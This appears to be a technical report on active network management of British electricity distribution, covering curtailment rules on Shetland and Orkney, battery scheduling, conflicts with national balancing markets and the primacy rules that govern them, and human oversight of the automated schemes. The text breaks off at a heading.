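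The upward case was more dangerous because ANM generators could push Sullom Voe below its minimum output, and protection would then disconnect it. The first rule would then cut every ANM generator to zero, and the islands would probably have had too little generation to hold the frequency.

In September 2015 SSEN added a fifth rule:

permitted ANM output = Sullom Voe + current ANM output − Sullom Voe's minimum − margin

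In the first example, with an assumed minimum of 5 MW and no margin, the limit is 8 + 3 − 5 = 6 MW. If the ANM generators' output rises by 1 MW and Sullom Voe's falls by 1 MW, the limit is still 6 MW. SSEN also disabled the reserve and Lerwick rules within the scheme by giving them large negative margins, so they could never produce the lowest limit, but kept both rules in its other operating tools.

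Under the new rule, the scheme kept the ANM generators' total output below the limit in a week of records from October 2016, but owners lost considerable output. On 14 October, the 0.5 MW North Hoo turbine, which was behind the 3 MW Luggie's Knowe turbine in the queue, was fully curtailed for 60 per cent of the day. Over 2016, Luggie's Knowe exported about 7.5 GWh and lost 1.94 GWh, or 21 per cent of what it could have produced.

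### Why staff took over the battery's schedule

NINES also used ANM to control a 1 MW battery at Lerwick and flexible electric heating in 234 homes. The battery could deliver 3 MWh at peak demand but needed about 4 MWh to recharge, because a quarter of the energy was lost in charging and discharging. Each day, the ANM software used forecasts to schedule the battery and heaters.

The software planned the battery's use from February to May 2015. Staff wrote the schedule for most of the rest of its first full year. Fan, Xu and Kockar (2019), in *Utilisation of Energy Storage to Improve Distributed Generation Connections and Network Operation*, and the NINES report give the results, which leave out days when the battery was out of service:

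| | ANM schedule | Manual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles completed | 98 | 190 |
| Energy delivered (MWh) | 138.7 | 491 |
| Average per cycle (MWh) | 1.42 | 2.58 |
| Share of the available 3 MWh used | 47.2% | 86.1% |

One cause was that the software mistakenly used 3 MWh as the energy requirement for both charging and discharging. The battery lost a quarter of the energy it took in, so it could give back only 2.25 MWh of every 3 MWh, and it never reached full charge unless staff intervened.

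The forecasts were a more serious problem. The software assumed a constant output from Sullom Voe, but the power station's turbines varied continually to balance supply and demand on the islands. The software therefore predicted curtailment at the wrong times and sometimes scheduled household heating at the evening peak. The designers had also expected 750 homes, a 6 MWh battery and a large electric boiler to take part. Most of that flexible demand never appeared, but nobody updated the software.

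From June 2015 staff charged the battery when demand was low and discharged it at the peak. This was much easier than the task the software had attempted, since demand follows a similar pattern every day. Their simple plan used the right figures and beat the software's elaborate plan, whose figures were wrong. This is weak evidence that people are generally better than software at scheduling batteries.

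The manual plan did little to reduce wind curtailment. Between September 2015 and November 2016, the battery used 940 MWh for charging, of which the scheme would otherwise have curtailed only 53 MWh. North Hoo was the only ANM generator for the first few months, and it was rarely curtailed then. Before the new rule, charging had even increased curtailment, because each extra megawatt of demand raised Sullom Voe's output by a megawatt and the reserve rule then lowered the wind limit by the same amount.

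The heaters stayed on the ANM schedule and avoided about 77 MWh of curtailment in a year, roughly a tenth of the energy they used flexibly. That is well above the 18 MWh that Heat Smart Orkney avoided in two years, but small compared with the losses at Luggie's Knowe.

SSEN then developed a real-time rule for the battery that needed no forecast. The battery would charge at the rate at which generation was being curtailed at that moment, up to its maximum charging rate. Kockar and colleagues estimated that this could save 1.2 GWh a year, assuming 300 full charges of 4 MWh, all from wind that would otherwise be wasted. In 2019, Fan and colleagues still listed assessing the rule as future work. By July 2020 the scheme controlled only generators, according to *Optimal Coordination of Active Network Management Schemes with Balancing Services Markets* (2020), a review by the consultants WSP, Cornwall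 Insight and Complete Strategy.

### Flexible Plug and Play: the price and the curtailment

In UK Power Networks' Flexible Plug and Play trial, a 7.2 MVA wind project was quoted £881,611 for a flexible connection and £3,508,930 for a conventional one. Whether the flexible connection is the better deal depends on how much output the project loses to curtailment.

A 7.2 MW wind farm with a production factor of 35 per cent produces about 22,000 MWh a year. If each lost megawatt-hour costs £75, the saving of £2.63 million would cover the loss of about 1,750 MWh a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. The owner therefore saves money overall if curtailment stays below about 8 per cent of output.

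The company's average curtailment seems to be far below that. UK Power Networks' *DSO Performance Panel report Q1* (2024) put the "curtailment efficiency" of generators with flexible connections at 99.0 per cent for 2023/24. If this is the share of available energy that they could export, they lost about 1 per cent. The figure covers all of the company's flexible generators, so it does not show how much the trial's own projects were curtailed.

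The company's schemes were also less demanding than Orkney's. In July 2020 it had 17 sites on 14 schemes, so at least 11 of the schemes controlled a single site. The rules for sharing cuts between sites made no difference on those schemes.

Generators also lose output when a DNO takes a line out of service for maintenance, and planners can reduce that loss without changing the control loop. UK Power Networks credited better forecasting around King's Lynn with 22.3 GWh of extra network access during planned outages in 2023/24, and set a target of 90 GWh for the following year. National Grid DSO's *DSO Performance Panel Submission* reports that improved outage planning avoided 242 GWh of curtailment in 2024/25. The company values this at £3.4 million for generators, or about £14 per megawatt-hour. The Rousay turbine lost more than ten times as much for each megawatt-hour, so the two figures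 are probably based on different definitions of income.

### Dunbar and Berwick

SP Energy Networks used ANM to protect transmission transformers at Dunbar and Berwick, in south-east Scotland. Each site has two 60 MVA transformers connecting the local network to the transmission grid. The company's *Accelerating Renewable Connections (ARC) Closedown Report* (2017) describes what happened when more generators wanted to connect.

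Dunbar already had 110.5 MW of generation and a minimum demand of about 10 MVA. Four new generators added 45 MW. On a windy night with low demand, about 145 MW could flow towards transformers with a combined capacity of 120 MVA, so the network could overload even with everything in service. Stronger transformers and lines would have cost about £20 million and taken until 2021.

Berwick had 43.6 MW of wind, and three more wind farms applied to connect another 54.6 MW. The site needs both transformers to carry the total of 98.2 MW, so ANM has to act only during a transformer outage.

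Because of this difference, ANM was temporary at Dunbar but could stay indefinitely at Berwick. SP Energy Networks and the developers had expected it to be permanent at Dunbar too. But much of the local demand came from industry, including a cement works, and if that demand fell sharply, the new generators would face heavy curtailment on ordinary days. Once the company explained the risk, the developers agreed to help pay for reinforcement. Their contracts gave them ANM connections first, then firm connections when the new equipment was ready. At Berwick, ANM cost each of two wind farms about £250,000, compared with £3.39 million for reinforcement.

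The trigger levels followed Currie's pattern. The trim level was 90 per cent of each transformer's 1,050-amp limit, the sequential trip was at 95 per cent and the global trip at 100 per cent. At 33,000 volts, this left about 3 MVA per transformer between trimming and the first trip. Dunbar's older intertrip stayed in place above these levels, in case the new scheme failed.

A sample contract requires the scheme to recalculate set points every 600 milliseconds and a generator's control system to receive an instruction within one second. The closedown report gives no measured response times or annual curtailment totals. The 2006 Orkney trial showed that a fast central calculation does not make turbines respond faster.

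The best operating evidence comes from an outage at Dunbar, where SP Energy Networks had added ANM control in 2015 to a 48 MW wind farm connected since 2008. The old intertrip would have disconnected the whole wind farm if the remaining transformer had come close to overloading. During the outage, the ANM scheme limited the wind farm's export and let it keep generating. The company published a graph of this but did not total the energy saved.

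One fault was that the project put the central controllers inside the transmission substations. These were close to the measurements, but the DNO's own staff could not enter them without arranging it with the transmission company. SP Energy Networks later moved both systems to a central location, which raised the cost of decommissioning well above the forecast.

### Farms that needed little or no curtailment

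The same project fitted small ANM systems at two farms where planners feared high voltage. Ruchlaw Mains, a pig farm, wanted to add 80 kW of solar panels to a new feed mill. The conventional offer included 1.3 km of new overhead line and cost about £160,000. A local controller that would reduce the panels' output if the voltage reached 252 V cost about £20,000.

Monitoring through the peak summer period then found no voltage rise, because even the mill's minimum demand absorbed everything the panels produced. The controller allowed the company to approve the panels, but it had no real overvoltage to correct, so the trial gave little evidence of how well it would work. The similar system at Penmanshiel Farm did have high voltages to correct.

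At Standhill Farm, near Hawick, the company found a cheaper alternative to ANM. A 200 kW plant that makes biogas from farm waste could export only 153 kW without raising the voltage too far, and a new line would have cost £821,000. Curtailment did not suit the plant because it has to run around the clock. The company took measurements along the line and found that it could lower the target voltage at the substation 12 km away. After it did so, the plant ran at full output. The work cost about £15,000.

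Monitoring also helped when a housing association wanted to put solar panels on 749 homes. The company approved about 95 per cent of them without curtailment or reinforcement. Site surveys in the same area found that installers had told the company about only 30 per cent of the small solar systems already there.

More detailed measurements can also show that a network is harder to control than it looked. On one 33,000-volt line, the half-hourly record showed a demand of just under 4 MW, while actual demand moved between 3.8 and 2.2 MW within 90 seconds. SP Energy Networks presents the difference as spare capacity that ANM could release to new generators. However, demand was changing by more than a quarter of the line's peak per minute, a rate between those of Currie's two most volatile scenarios. A single 90-second sample cannot show how common such swings are, but if they were common, the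 scheme would need a wide operating margin, which would use up some of the capacity it released.

### The size of the British fleet

In July 2020, British distribution ANM schemes controlled about 1.3 GW of generation, mostly wind and solar. WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy collected the figures from the DNOs.

| DNO | ANM generation (MW) | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Powergrid | 770 | Four, including three generators totalling 550 MW at Blyth |
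| SSEN | 160 | Orkney, Shetland, Western Isles, Isle of Wight |
| SP Energy Networks | 152 | Dunbar and Berwick |
| UK Power Networks | 114 | 14 mostly single-site schemes |
| Western Power Distribution | 108 | Schemes across 16 areas |
| Electricity North West | 0 | None |
| Total | 1,304 | |

Two of these entries are doubtful, because elsewhere the same review gives 43 MW for SSEN and 190 MW for Western Power Distribution. Using those figures brings the total to 1,269 MW, which still rounds to 1.3 GW.

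Capacity is a poor guide to how much experience each company had. The three generators at Blyth made up more than 40 per cent of the national total, while Orkney's 23 generators made up less than 2 per cent. Response times also varied widely. SSEN's schemes generally responded within 30 seconds. Western Power Distribution's took at least a minute, split equally between communications and the generator's response, and some other schemes acted in less than a second.

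Western Power Distribution reported extremely low curtailment, but at the end of 2019 only 190 MW of the 2.94 GW of generation that had accepted its ANM terms had connected. The first generators in a queue usually lose little output, so this result provides almost no evidence of how much the rest would lose.

The total has grown since. UK Power Networks and Western Power Distribution alone had another 3.8 GW of accepted offers in 2020, and SSEN expected to bring about 1.3 GW in southern England under ANM by October 2021. UK Power Networks has since brought more than 313 MW of flexible connections into service in a single year, nearly three times its total ANM capacity in 2020. But flexible connections include more than ANM generators, and not all accepted offers are built, so these figures cannot be added up to give a current total for each DNO.

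DNOs have also begun paying customers to use more electricity when generators would otherwise be curtailed. According to National Grid DSO's *Flexibility Market Insights Report January 2026* (2026), the company's FlexUp scheme does this in 23 zones covering half of its network. An earlier trial of the same idea in three zones shifted 498 MWh over 3,800 events in one summer, an average of 131 kWh per event. That trial aimed to postpone network reinforcement, so its results do not show how much curtailment FlexUp will prevent.

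### Control by law in Germany and by inverter in Australia

Germany began curtailing large generators on its local networks in 2009 and later extended the system to plants as small as 100 kW. WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy describe how it worked in 2020. Larger plants were linked to the distribution company's control room, while smaller ones responded to signals sent through the power lines. Both the transmission operator and the distribution company could order cuts, which they planned from forecasts. Under federal law, the order of curtailment depended on the type of plant, not on its connection date as it does on Orkney.

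Most of the curtailment came from limits on the transmission grid. The consultants suggest that these limits are often reached first, and that the resulting cuts relieve the local lines before they can overload. Under the 3 per cent rule, German network companies also had to build new capacity once curtailment passed a set amount, a protection that generators on Orkney do not have.

Control of household solar panels in Australia is much more local. Many homes have a fixed export limit of 5 kW, and the inverter, which converts the panels' output to alternating current, also responds to the voltage at the house. It can switch off, reduce its real power or absorb reactive power. Absorbing reactive power can also reduce the energy delivered when the inverter is near its rated capacity. An inverter rated at 5 kVA that absorbs 3 kvar can deliver only 4 kW of real power, because the squares of real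 and reactive power cannot add up to more than the square of the rating.

This arrangement has no central controller or communications link, so a radio fault cannot shut down a household's panels. But an inverter measures only its own voltage, so it cannot account for whether a neighbour could make the same reduction at lower cost. Panels on the house at the far end of a line, where voltage tends to be highest, may be curtailed repeatedly.

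The Australian *Curtailment and Network Voltage Analysis Study (CANVAS)* found that the effects were very uneven. On extreme days, some sites lost 46 to 95 per cent of their generation. It also found that owners mostly could not see the loss and had little means of predicting it before they bought the panels.

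## When local curtailment cancels national balancing

Every megawatt that an ANM scheme adds or removes on a local network also affects the national balance between supply and demand. When the schemes were few and small, the national system operator (National Grid ESO until 2024, NESO since) could largely ignore them. But it now buys part of its balancing from generators on distribution networks, and some of these generators share a network constraint with generators that ANM controls.

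NESO's main tool is the Balancing Mechanism, a market that runs in half-hour periods. An hour before each period, generators submit their expected output, a price for producing more (an offer) and a price for producing less (a bid). NESO accepts the cheapest combination that meets its needs. It also has contracts for reserve, which typically takes about 20 minutes to arrive, and for frequency response, which takes seconds.

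### Paying for 5 MW and getting nothing

Suppose the line out of a district can carry 30 MW and is full. A gas plant produces 10 MW and an ANM wind farm produces 20 MW, although there is enough wind for it to produce 28 MW. The scheme does not control the gas plant, which connected before the scheme existed. Orkney's firm and non-firm generators are unmanaged in the same way. Elsewhere, some generators are too small for the DNO to include.

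The country is short of power, so NESO accepts the gas plant's offer to produce 5 MW more.

| Step | Gas plant (MW) | Wind farm (MW) | Export from the district (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| The gas plant follows it | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| ANM trims the wind farm | 15 | 15 | 30 |

At £80 per megawatt-hour, half an hour of this costs NESO £200, and the country has no more electricity than before. NESO has to buy another 5 MW elsewhere, perhaps at £100 per megawatt-hour, for a further £250. The wind farm's owner loses 2.5 MWh of sales without compensation, and gas has replaced wind. Yet the gas plant delivered what it sold, and the scheme kept the line within its limit.

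The scheme can cancel part of a national balancing action even if it was not curtailing any generators beforehand. If the line had room for only 2 MW more, the country would gain only 2 MW of the 5 MW that NESO paid for.

The reverse happens when the country has too much power. NESO accepts the gas plant's bid to drop from 10 MW to 5 MW, and the export falls to 25 MW. Once the flow has stayed low for long enough, the scheme gives the spare 5 MW to the wind farm, whose output rises to 25 MW. The export returns to 30 MW, and NESO has to buy a second reduction.

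Changes in consumption have the same effect. If NESO pays a factory in the district to use 5 MW more, the scheme lets the wind farm produce 5 MW more. Heat Smart Orkney relied on this effect to help the Rousay turbine, but it makes NESO's purchase worthless. NESO's former Demand Turn Up service was especially prone to this problem because it ran when demand was low and the sun was strong, which is when ANM schemes are most likely to be curtailing generators.

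### When the country ends up with less

On a network with loops, the scheme can remove more output than NESO bought. In the earlier loop, one-third of wind farm B's output and two-thirds of the output from A's site flow through A's line. If an unmanaged generator at A's site adds 3 MW, the flow on that line rises by 2 MW. If the line is already full and B is the newest generator, the scheme has to cut B by 6 MW to offset that rise. Total output then falls by 3 MW, although NESO paid for a 3 MW increase.

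Differences in speed can have the same effect on a simple network. At Seal Sands in north-east England, an unmanaged gas generator can increase its output faster than the ANM generators can reduce theirs. The scheme then trips the ANM generators completely. WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy set out these conflicts in a 2020 study for National Grid ESO and Western Power Distribution, which describes the Seal Sands case as a risk, not as a recorded incident. If it happened in the example above, the gas plant would add 5 MW and the wind farm would lose 20 MW.

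A curtailment scheme that takes over a minute to act would not interfere with some frequency response contracts, which require only 20 seconds of output. It would still cancel most of the output required by a reserve contract, which can last two hours.

### Voltage can reverse the conflict

The study defined nine test cases. Two were the increase and the decrease described above. Three others covered ANM generators that sell a service and then cannot deliver it, ANM generators excluded from markets, and a planned system for curtailing generators on the transmission grid. The other four concerned CLASS, a system that Electricity North West uses to sell balancing services to the national system operator by adjusting its own transformers.

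CLASS lowers the voltage slightly, which reduces customers' consumption. If the local constraint is thermal, lower consumption leaves more surplus power on the line, so ANM cuts generation and cancels the benefit. But if the constraint is high voltage, the lower voltage relieves it, so ANM lets generators produce more. NESO then gets a larger response than it asked for, which could overcorrect the frequency.

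| Service that CLASS provides | Thermal constraint | Voltage constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the voltage to reduce demand | ANM cuts generation and cancels the service | ANM releases generation and strengthens it |
| Raise the voltage to increase demand | ANM releases generation and cancels the service | ANM cuts generation and strengthens it |
| Absorb reactive power to lower the voltage | No conflict described | ANM releases generation, which raises the voltage again |

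In 2020 these conflicts were hypothetical, because the company had no ANM scheme and offered only the first of the three services. Its ANM system went live in January 2025, according to SP Electricity North West's *Operational Decision Making Framework* (2026). The company had told the consultants that it planned to avoid conflicts by using CLASS mainly where demand exceeds generation, contracting for less than CLASS can deliver, and, provided the network stayed within its limits, letting the ANM system block its own responses when they would undo a CLASS action.

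### Where the £8.5 million comes from

In August 2020, the consultants put the unmanaged generation behind ANM constraints at around 14 GW, more than ten times the capacity that ANM controlled. Nearly all of it was in the areas of UK Power Networks (7.3 GW) and Western Power Distribution (6.94 GW). The Western Power Distribution figure includes about 1.7 GW that had accepted a connection offer but not yet connected.

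ANM can only cut or release the generators it controls, so it cannot cancel 14 GW of instructions. For wind and solar, the consultants therefore limited the calculation to the ANM capacity of each type, again including projects not yet built. They estimated that poor coordination could cost consumers about £8.5 million a year in the Balancing Mechanism.

| Potential annual cost (£ million) | Gas | Wind | Solar | Total |
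|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying replacements for cancelled bids and offers | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Less competition because ANM generators stay out | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 8.5 |

(The rows and columns do not all add up exactly because of rounding.)

To calculate the wind figure, the consultants used 2019 prices and found 823 half-hours in which NESO's predecessor would have accepted a wind farm's bid. They assumed that ANM schemes curtail for 1 per cent of the year, about 88 hours, when wind and solar output is high. Forty of the half-hours fell within those 88 hours. Cancelling one megawatt in each of the 40 amounts to 20 MWh, which cost about £1,000 to replace at the most expensive accepted price, or £50 per megawatt-hour. For all 717 MW of ANM wind, the cost is £0.7 million.

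In the same calculation for solar, the report says that 40 of 313 half-hours coincided with curtailment and gives this as 17.2 per cent, but it is 12.8 per cent. Solar accounts for the largest share of the cancelled bids.

The 1 per cent figure came from Western Power Distribution's schemes, where few of the generators in the queue had connected. If schemes curtailed for 2 per cent of the year, the cost of cancelled instructions would roughly double. The study's £8.5 million estimate of the possible loss also assumed that generators on distribution networks would take part widely in the Balancing Mechanism, although few did in 2020.

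The competition figure is even more fragile because it depends on the consultants' assumption that a tenth of ANM generators would join the market if nothing discouraged them. For gas, that is only 17 MW, but at a benefit of £162,000 per megawatt it accounts for £2.8 million, a third of the £8.5 million.

By May 2021 the estimate had risen to between £40 million and £110 million a year. In their final report, WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy added reserve and frequency response, but this explains little of the increase, because with the most valuable remedy and 2019 prices, £85.8 million of the £103.6 million benefit still came from the Balancing Mechanism. To estimate curtailment, they replaced the flat 1 per cent with three levels of risk based on the share of demand that local renewables were meeting. They also cut the figure for unmanaged generation from around 14 GW to "at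 least 7GW".

The estimate rose tenfold for the same market and year, so it depends heavily on its assumptions. It still supports the consultants' view that the problem was worth solving, particularly because a cancelled instruction can also leave the country short of power at a critical moment.

### Excluding generators from the market

The simplest remedy is to stop buying balancing services from places where ANM might interfere. In 2016 the national system operator barred providers of a fast frequency service from being in "an existing area of Active Network Management". In 2020 it excluded anyone with an ANM connection from an emergency service for reducing generation when demand was low.

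This costs little to administer, but it reduces competition all year to avoid a conflict that, according to the study, would occur in 1 per cent of hours. It can also exclude the wrong generators. In the worked example, NESO bought from the gas plant, which has no ANM connection, so a ban on ANM generators would not have helped. A ban on every generator behind an ANM constraint would have worked, but it would exclude many gigawatts of capacity. It would also be hard to enforce, because DNOs had no formal duty to tell unmanaged generators that a scheme was operating around them.

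The Balancing Mechanism has no such ban. If an ANM generator sells an increase in output and the scheme then curtails it, the generator bears the cost of not delivering. This discourages some ANM generators from taking part, but the gas plant in the example delivers in full and pays nothing.

### Forecasts and earlier decisions

A DNO could forecast when curtailment is likely, rather than exclude generators permanently. In their October 2020 report on remedies, WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy describe two ways to use the forecast.

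The DNO could send generators a curtailment forecast for each half-hour, at least a day ahead. An ANM wind farm could then sell reserve on a calm night and stay out of the market on a windy afternoon. DNOs would need new communication links with generators and much better short-term forecasting, since most of their experience was in forecasting years ahead. A forecast also gives the gas plant no reason to hold back, because it receives the same payment whether or not ANM cancels its output.

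Alternatively, the DNO could send the forecast to NESO, which would account for the risk when comparing prices. If an £80 offer has a 20 per cent chance of being cancelled, each megawatt-hour that reaches the country costs £80 ÷ 0.8 = £100 on average, so a £95 offer from an unconstrained area would be better. This approach works for both increases and decreases in output, and lets ANM generators compete.

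However, consumers would bear a risk that generators now bear, because NESO would pay for services that a network problem had prevented. The DNO would have to report afterwards which failures it had caused. Generators would also find it harder to see why NESO had rejected a cheap offer.

A DNO could remove the uncertainty by fixing each ANM generator's curtailment before the market closes, so that everyone knows the set points. But wind forecasts an hour ahead are inexact, so the DNO would have to curtail more to be safe. That would lose the advantage of real-time control, and the consultants dropped the idea.

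### Holding freed capacity back

Reductions have a more direct remedy. When NESO tells the gas plant to drop by 5 MW, it also tells the DNO to leave 5 MW of the line's capacity unused. The scheme then works to a limit of 25 MW instead of 30 MW until the instruction ends, so the wind farm stays at 20 MW and the national system gets the full 5 MW reduction.

The wind farm loses very little, since the 5 MW of room exists only because of NESO's instruction. A simpler version freezes all set points until the instruction ends. It needs no calculation, but if local demand rose by 3 MW during the freeze, the wind farm could not use that room either.

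On networks with loops, the amount to hold depends on how strongly each generator affects the constraint. The DNO is more likely than NESO to know this, so sending the instruction through the DNO's control room would be safer, though slower, than sending it straight to the scheme.

National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2021) describes a simulation of the idea on a model of the network around North Tawton, in Western Power Distribution's south-west region. The scheme detected spare capacity but did not release it because it had received a hold instruction. The simulation shows that the logic works on one model, with invented balancing instructions and an invented ANM scheme.

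The same approach fails for increases. To make room for the gas plant's extra 5 MW, the scheme would have to cut the wind farm by 5 MW in advance. That would leave the country 5 MW shorter of power, and NESO would have to use the gas plant's extra output to replace the lost wind power. The consultants thought this might be worthwhile for frequency response, which needs small amounts for short periods, but later dropped the idea because of the extra curtailment.

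The final report scored each remedy for technical, regulatory and commercial readiness, complexity and extra curtailment. A low total is better.

| Remedy | Difficulty (out of 25) | Estimated benefit (£ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back capacity after a reduction | 13 | 31–44 |
| Send curtailment forecasts to generators | 14 | 79–110 |
| Let NESO allow for the risk in its choices | 16 | 104–138 |
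| Make room before an increase | 16 | Dropped |
| Fix curtailment before the market closes | 19 | Dropped |

The lower figure in each range uses 2019 data and the higher figure uses 2020 data. The consultants did not fully assess the cost of the remedies, so the table cannot show which is the best value. The benefits also overlap. Holding capacity back looks like the sensible first step, because it is the easiest remedy and almost completely prevents half of the conflict. For increases, NESO can only buy where the line has room.

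### Deciding whose instruction has priority

The industry calls rules on competing instructions "primacy rules". In a 2021 plan, the government and Ofgem asked the network companies to write them. DNV's *Primacy rules cost benefit analysis* (2022) examined the worked case with reserve instead of the Balancing Mechanism, where a reserve generator increases its output and ANM curtails a different generator.

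A priority rule cannot make a full line carry more power. If NESO's instruction to the gas plant has priority, other generation in the district must still fall by 5 MW. The rule matters only when NESO wants a reduction. If NESO has priority, the scheme keeps the freed 5 MW of capacity unused and the wind farm's owner gives up a possible gain. If the DNO has priority, the wind farm uses that capacity and consumers pay for a second reduction elsewhere.

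The network companies published a first set of rules in March 2023. SP Energy Networks' *ONP P5 trial learnings report* (2023) covers a trial of one of these rules with National Grid ESO. The trial dealt with conflicts between the Balancing Mechanism and flexibility that a DNO buys. This is an easier problem than ANM because a DNO can often schedule its purchases in advance. A second set of rules followed in the Energy Networks Association's *Primacy Rules for ESO/DNO Coordination* (2024). The association's *Primacy Rules for Service Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes cases in which NESO's action adds to a distribution constraint from those in which it relieves one.

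The network companies still had concerns after rules were published. In the Energy Networks Association's *ENA response to NESO Reformed National Pricing Call for Input* (2026), they rated their confidence in NESO's proposed principles for reforming dispatch three out of five. They objected that the principles did not mention DNOs' needs, and said that primacy rules "must be developed and applied" before their confidence could rise.

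Elexon, the company that settles payments in the Balancing Mechanism, is now responsible for aligning the two sets of markets. Under Ofgem's *Market Facilitator Governance Framework Document 2026-2028* (2025), DNOs and NESO must follow the market rules that Elexon issues. Elexon began with ten rules, according to The Energyst's *Elexon starts operations in new market facilitator role to transform flexibility markets*. Ofgem has given Elexon until 31 March 2028 to align DNOs' services, NESO's services and the Balancing Mechanism where this benefits the whole system (Elexon, 2026).

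Energy Live News' *Elexon resets flexibility market plan* (2026) reported that primacy and competing instructions were still on Elexon's list of work to examine in July 2026. The article describes primacy as deciding which operator takes priority when different markets call on the same asset. A rule limited to that would not cover the worked case, in which NESO instructs the gas plant and ANM instructs the wind farm. Neither generator receives conflicting instructions, and the conflict appears only in the total flow through the line.

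### What NESO can see

A priority rule works only if NESO knows when a constraint is full. In 2020 it received little of this information. SP Energy Networks sent alarms when its schemes were active, SSEN shared only planning information, and most other links were limited or did not exist.

Western Power Distribution was building a direct link between its control room and NESO's. The link would show NESO the total output of each type of generator for each point where the distribution network meets the transmission grid. From this NESO could work out how much capacity was left at that point. But the totals would not show whether a 33,000-volt line deeper in the network was full, so the link alone would not warn NESO about the gas plant in the example.

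The consultants expected secure nationwide links to take longer than most of the other changes, possibly more than five years. Some DNOs have since made progress. *DNO:DSO Code of Practice* (Taylor and Eyre-Walker, 2026) sets out SP Energy Networks' procedures, under which its control room exchanges live data with NESO and reports local actions that could materially affect the transmission system. The control room still makes all operational decisions on the distribution network. Elexon plans to assess whether one system could send instructions for both local and national markets. The National Cyber Security Centre will review the design before wider implementation.

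Counts from 2025 or 2026 of how often ANM has cancelled a paid instruction are hard to find. NESO and a DNO could produce such a count by comparing accepted bids and offers with the ANM scheme's set points for the same half-hours. This would replace the assumptions behind the 2020 and 2021 estimates with evidence.

### ANM that enforces transmission limits

Many ANM schemes also protect equipment on the transmission grid, which brings them closer to NESO's own work. At Blyth, Northern Powergrid's scheme limits three generators with a total capacity of 550 MW because the transmission transformers can carry only 440 MVA, or 220 MVA if one fails. The scheme first cuts part of a biomass plant's output, then two wind farms, and does not limit the rest of the biomass plant. The wind farms connected while the plant was supplying a neighbouring factory directly. After the factory closed, all of the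 plant's output went to the grid.

In 2020, three of Western Power Distribution's 16 ANM areas also managed transmission limits. SP Energy Networks was planning a larger scheme in Dumfries and Galloway. It would cover 11 connection points with the transmission grid, about 500 MW of existing generation and another 400 MW under contract. Five sites there, totalling 120 MW, had an older system that disconnected them when the network was overloaded.

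Such a scheme can undo NESO's work even when its own limit is not at risk. Suppose NESO pays a generator in the district to cut its output by 5 MW because a transmission line 100 km away is overloaded. The local scheme measures only the nearby transformer, so it detects 5 MW of spare capacity and lets a curtailed wind farm generate 5 MW more, which leaves the distant line as overloaded as before.

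The Dumfries and Galloway design included a possible solution. The scheme would normally run by itself, but it would switch to a second mode and hold the capacity back when NESO accepted a bid from an ANM generator or called on another service. SP Energy Networks could overrule the hold if it caused problems on its own network. This amounts to a priority rule, though in 2020 the companies had not yet agreed on the details.

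The scheme would also have to work with the Generation Export Management System, which the national system operator was developing to curtail generators on the transmission grid and expected to have running in 2022. That system chooses generators by price and pays them for lost output, whereas ANM schemes usually curtail generators in order of connection and without payment. Two neighbouring wind farms could therefore be curtailed to relieve the same transmission line, with only one of them paid. If the ANM scheme acts first, NESO pays nothing for the relief, so it has little financial reason to prefer curtailing the generator it would have to pay.

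## How much authority the software has, and what people keep

An ANM scheme cuts a wind farm's output without approval from the control room. The owner agreed to such cuts when signing the connection agreement. But engineers chose the limits the software works within, and staff can take it out of service at any time.

### Who sets what

*DNO:DSO Code of Practice Network Operation* (Taylor and Eyre-Walker, 2026) divides the work at SP Energy Networks between several teams and two layers of software. A central platform collects data on the whole network and passes it to a separate controller for each constrained zone. Each controller then calculates which customers to curtail.

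| Decision | Who or what makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the scheme | Network planning engineers | Before customers connect |
| Changes to settings | Network operations staff | When customers, switching or operating conditions change |
| Which customer to curtail, and by how much | Zone controller | Continuously |
| Whether to override the scheme | Control room engineers | At any time |
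| What to record and report | Data staff | Afterwards, with totals published each quarter |

The zone controller can disconnect a site, but it can't choose the order of curtailment. It applies the rule "last in, first off", which the code contrasts with "real-time manual judgement". Once a DNO has written the queue into its contracts, its engineers can't favour one wind farm over another either.

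Control rooms can adjust a scheme as well as switch it on and off. At National Grid's distribution business, Hood's standard lets engineers choose from four modes for each customer's site: automatic control, set points sent by hand, a hold on any increase, and the preset fail-safe output. On Orkney, SSEN's control room can turn off a single zone or the whole scheme. For network automation in general, SSEN's *Automation Schemes and Devices* allows only people authorised for the equipment's voltage to intervene by hand, although control engineers may also operate it remotely.

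Engineers also change the limits when generators are curtailed more than expected. UK Power Networks' *DSO Performance Panel Report* (2026) describes daily monitoring that identified sites where this had happened. Staff responded by rescheduling maintenance, revising some circuit ratings and using ratings that vary with the weather. The control software could not have made these changes, because it uses the circuit ratings it is given. Curtailment efficiency for the year was 98.6 per cent, down from 98.9 the year before, while the number of connected sites grew.

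### Checking changes and auditing cuts

A scheme's behaviour depends on its settings as much as on its program, and both can change over time, for example when a new wind farm joins the queue or a supplier updates the panel at a customer's site. Hood's standard requires records of the settings, the test results and the panel's software version. After a significant change to the scheme, the network or a connection, engineers must review the original design assessment. At least six weeks before a scheme or panel goes live, they must also agree with the control room on what its staff need to see and control.

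The company planned to audit at least one scheme in each of its licence areas six months after the standard took effect. These audits can show whether engineers generally follow the standard, but they would easily miss a wrong setting in a scheme that wasn't audited.

Engineers had until May 2020 to assess every existing scheme and until the end of 2022 to correct the defects, according to *Requirements for Load Management Schemes* (Hood, 2023). The June 2023 edition still requires staff to complete any missing assessments urgently, so the company evidently thought some might be outstanding.

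Some errors would never raise an alarm. In the earlier example, the scheme has to remove 3 MW, and the queue requires 2 MW from G3 and 1 MW from G2. If someone enters G2 and G3 in the wrong order, the scheme takes all 3 MW from G2 and none from G3. The cable is safe and every generator is following its set point, but G2's owner is losing three times as much output as the contract allows.

SP Energy Networks would not necessarily notice a wrong cut. Its staff record and total the curtailment, but as Taylor and Eyre-Walker explain, they do not routinely check afterwards whether each cut matched the scheme's arrangements and the customer's access rights. Under "last in, first off", such a check would be fairly easy to automate. A program could search the records for periods when the scheme was curtailing an older generator while a newer one behind the same constraint was still exporting. It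 would have to ignore the first minute or so of each cut, while the newer generator was still responding.

### The argument for delegating more

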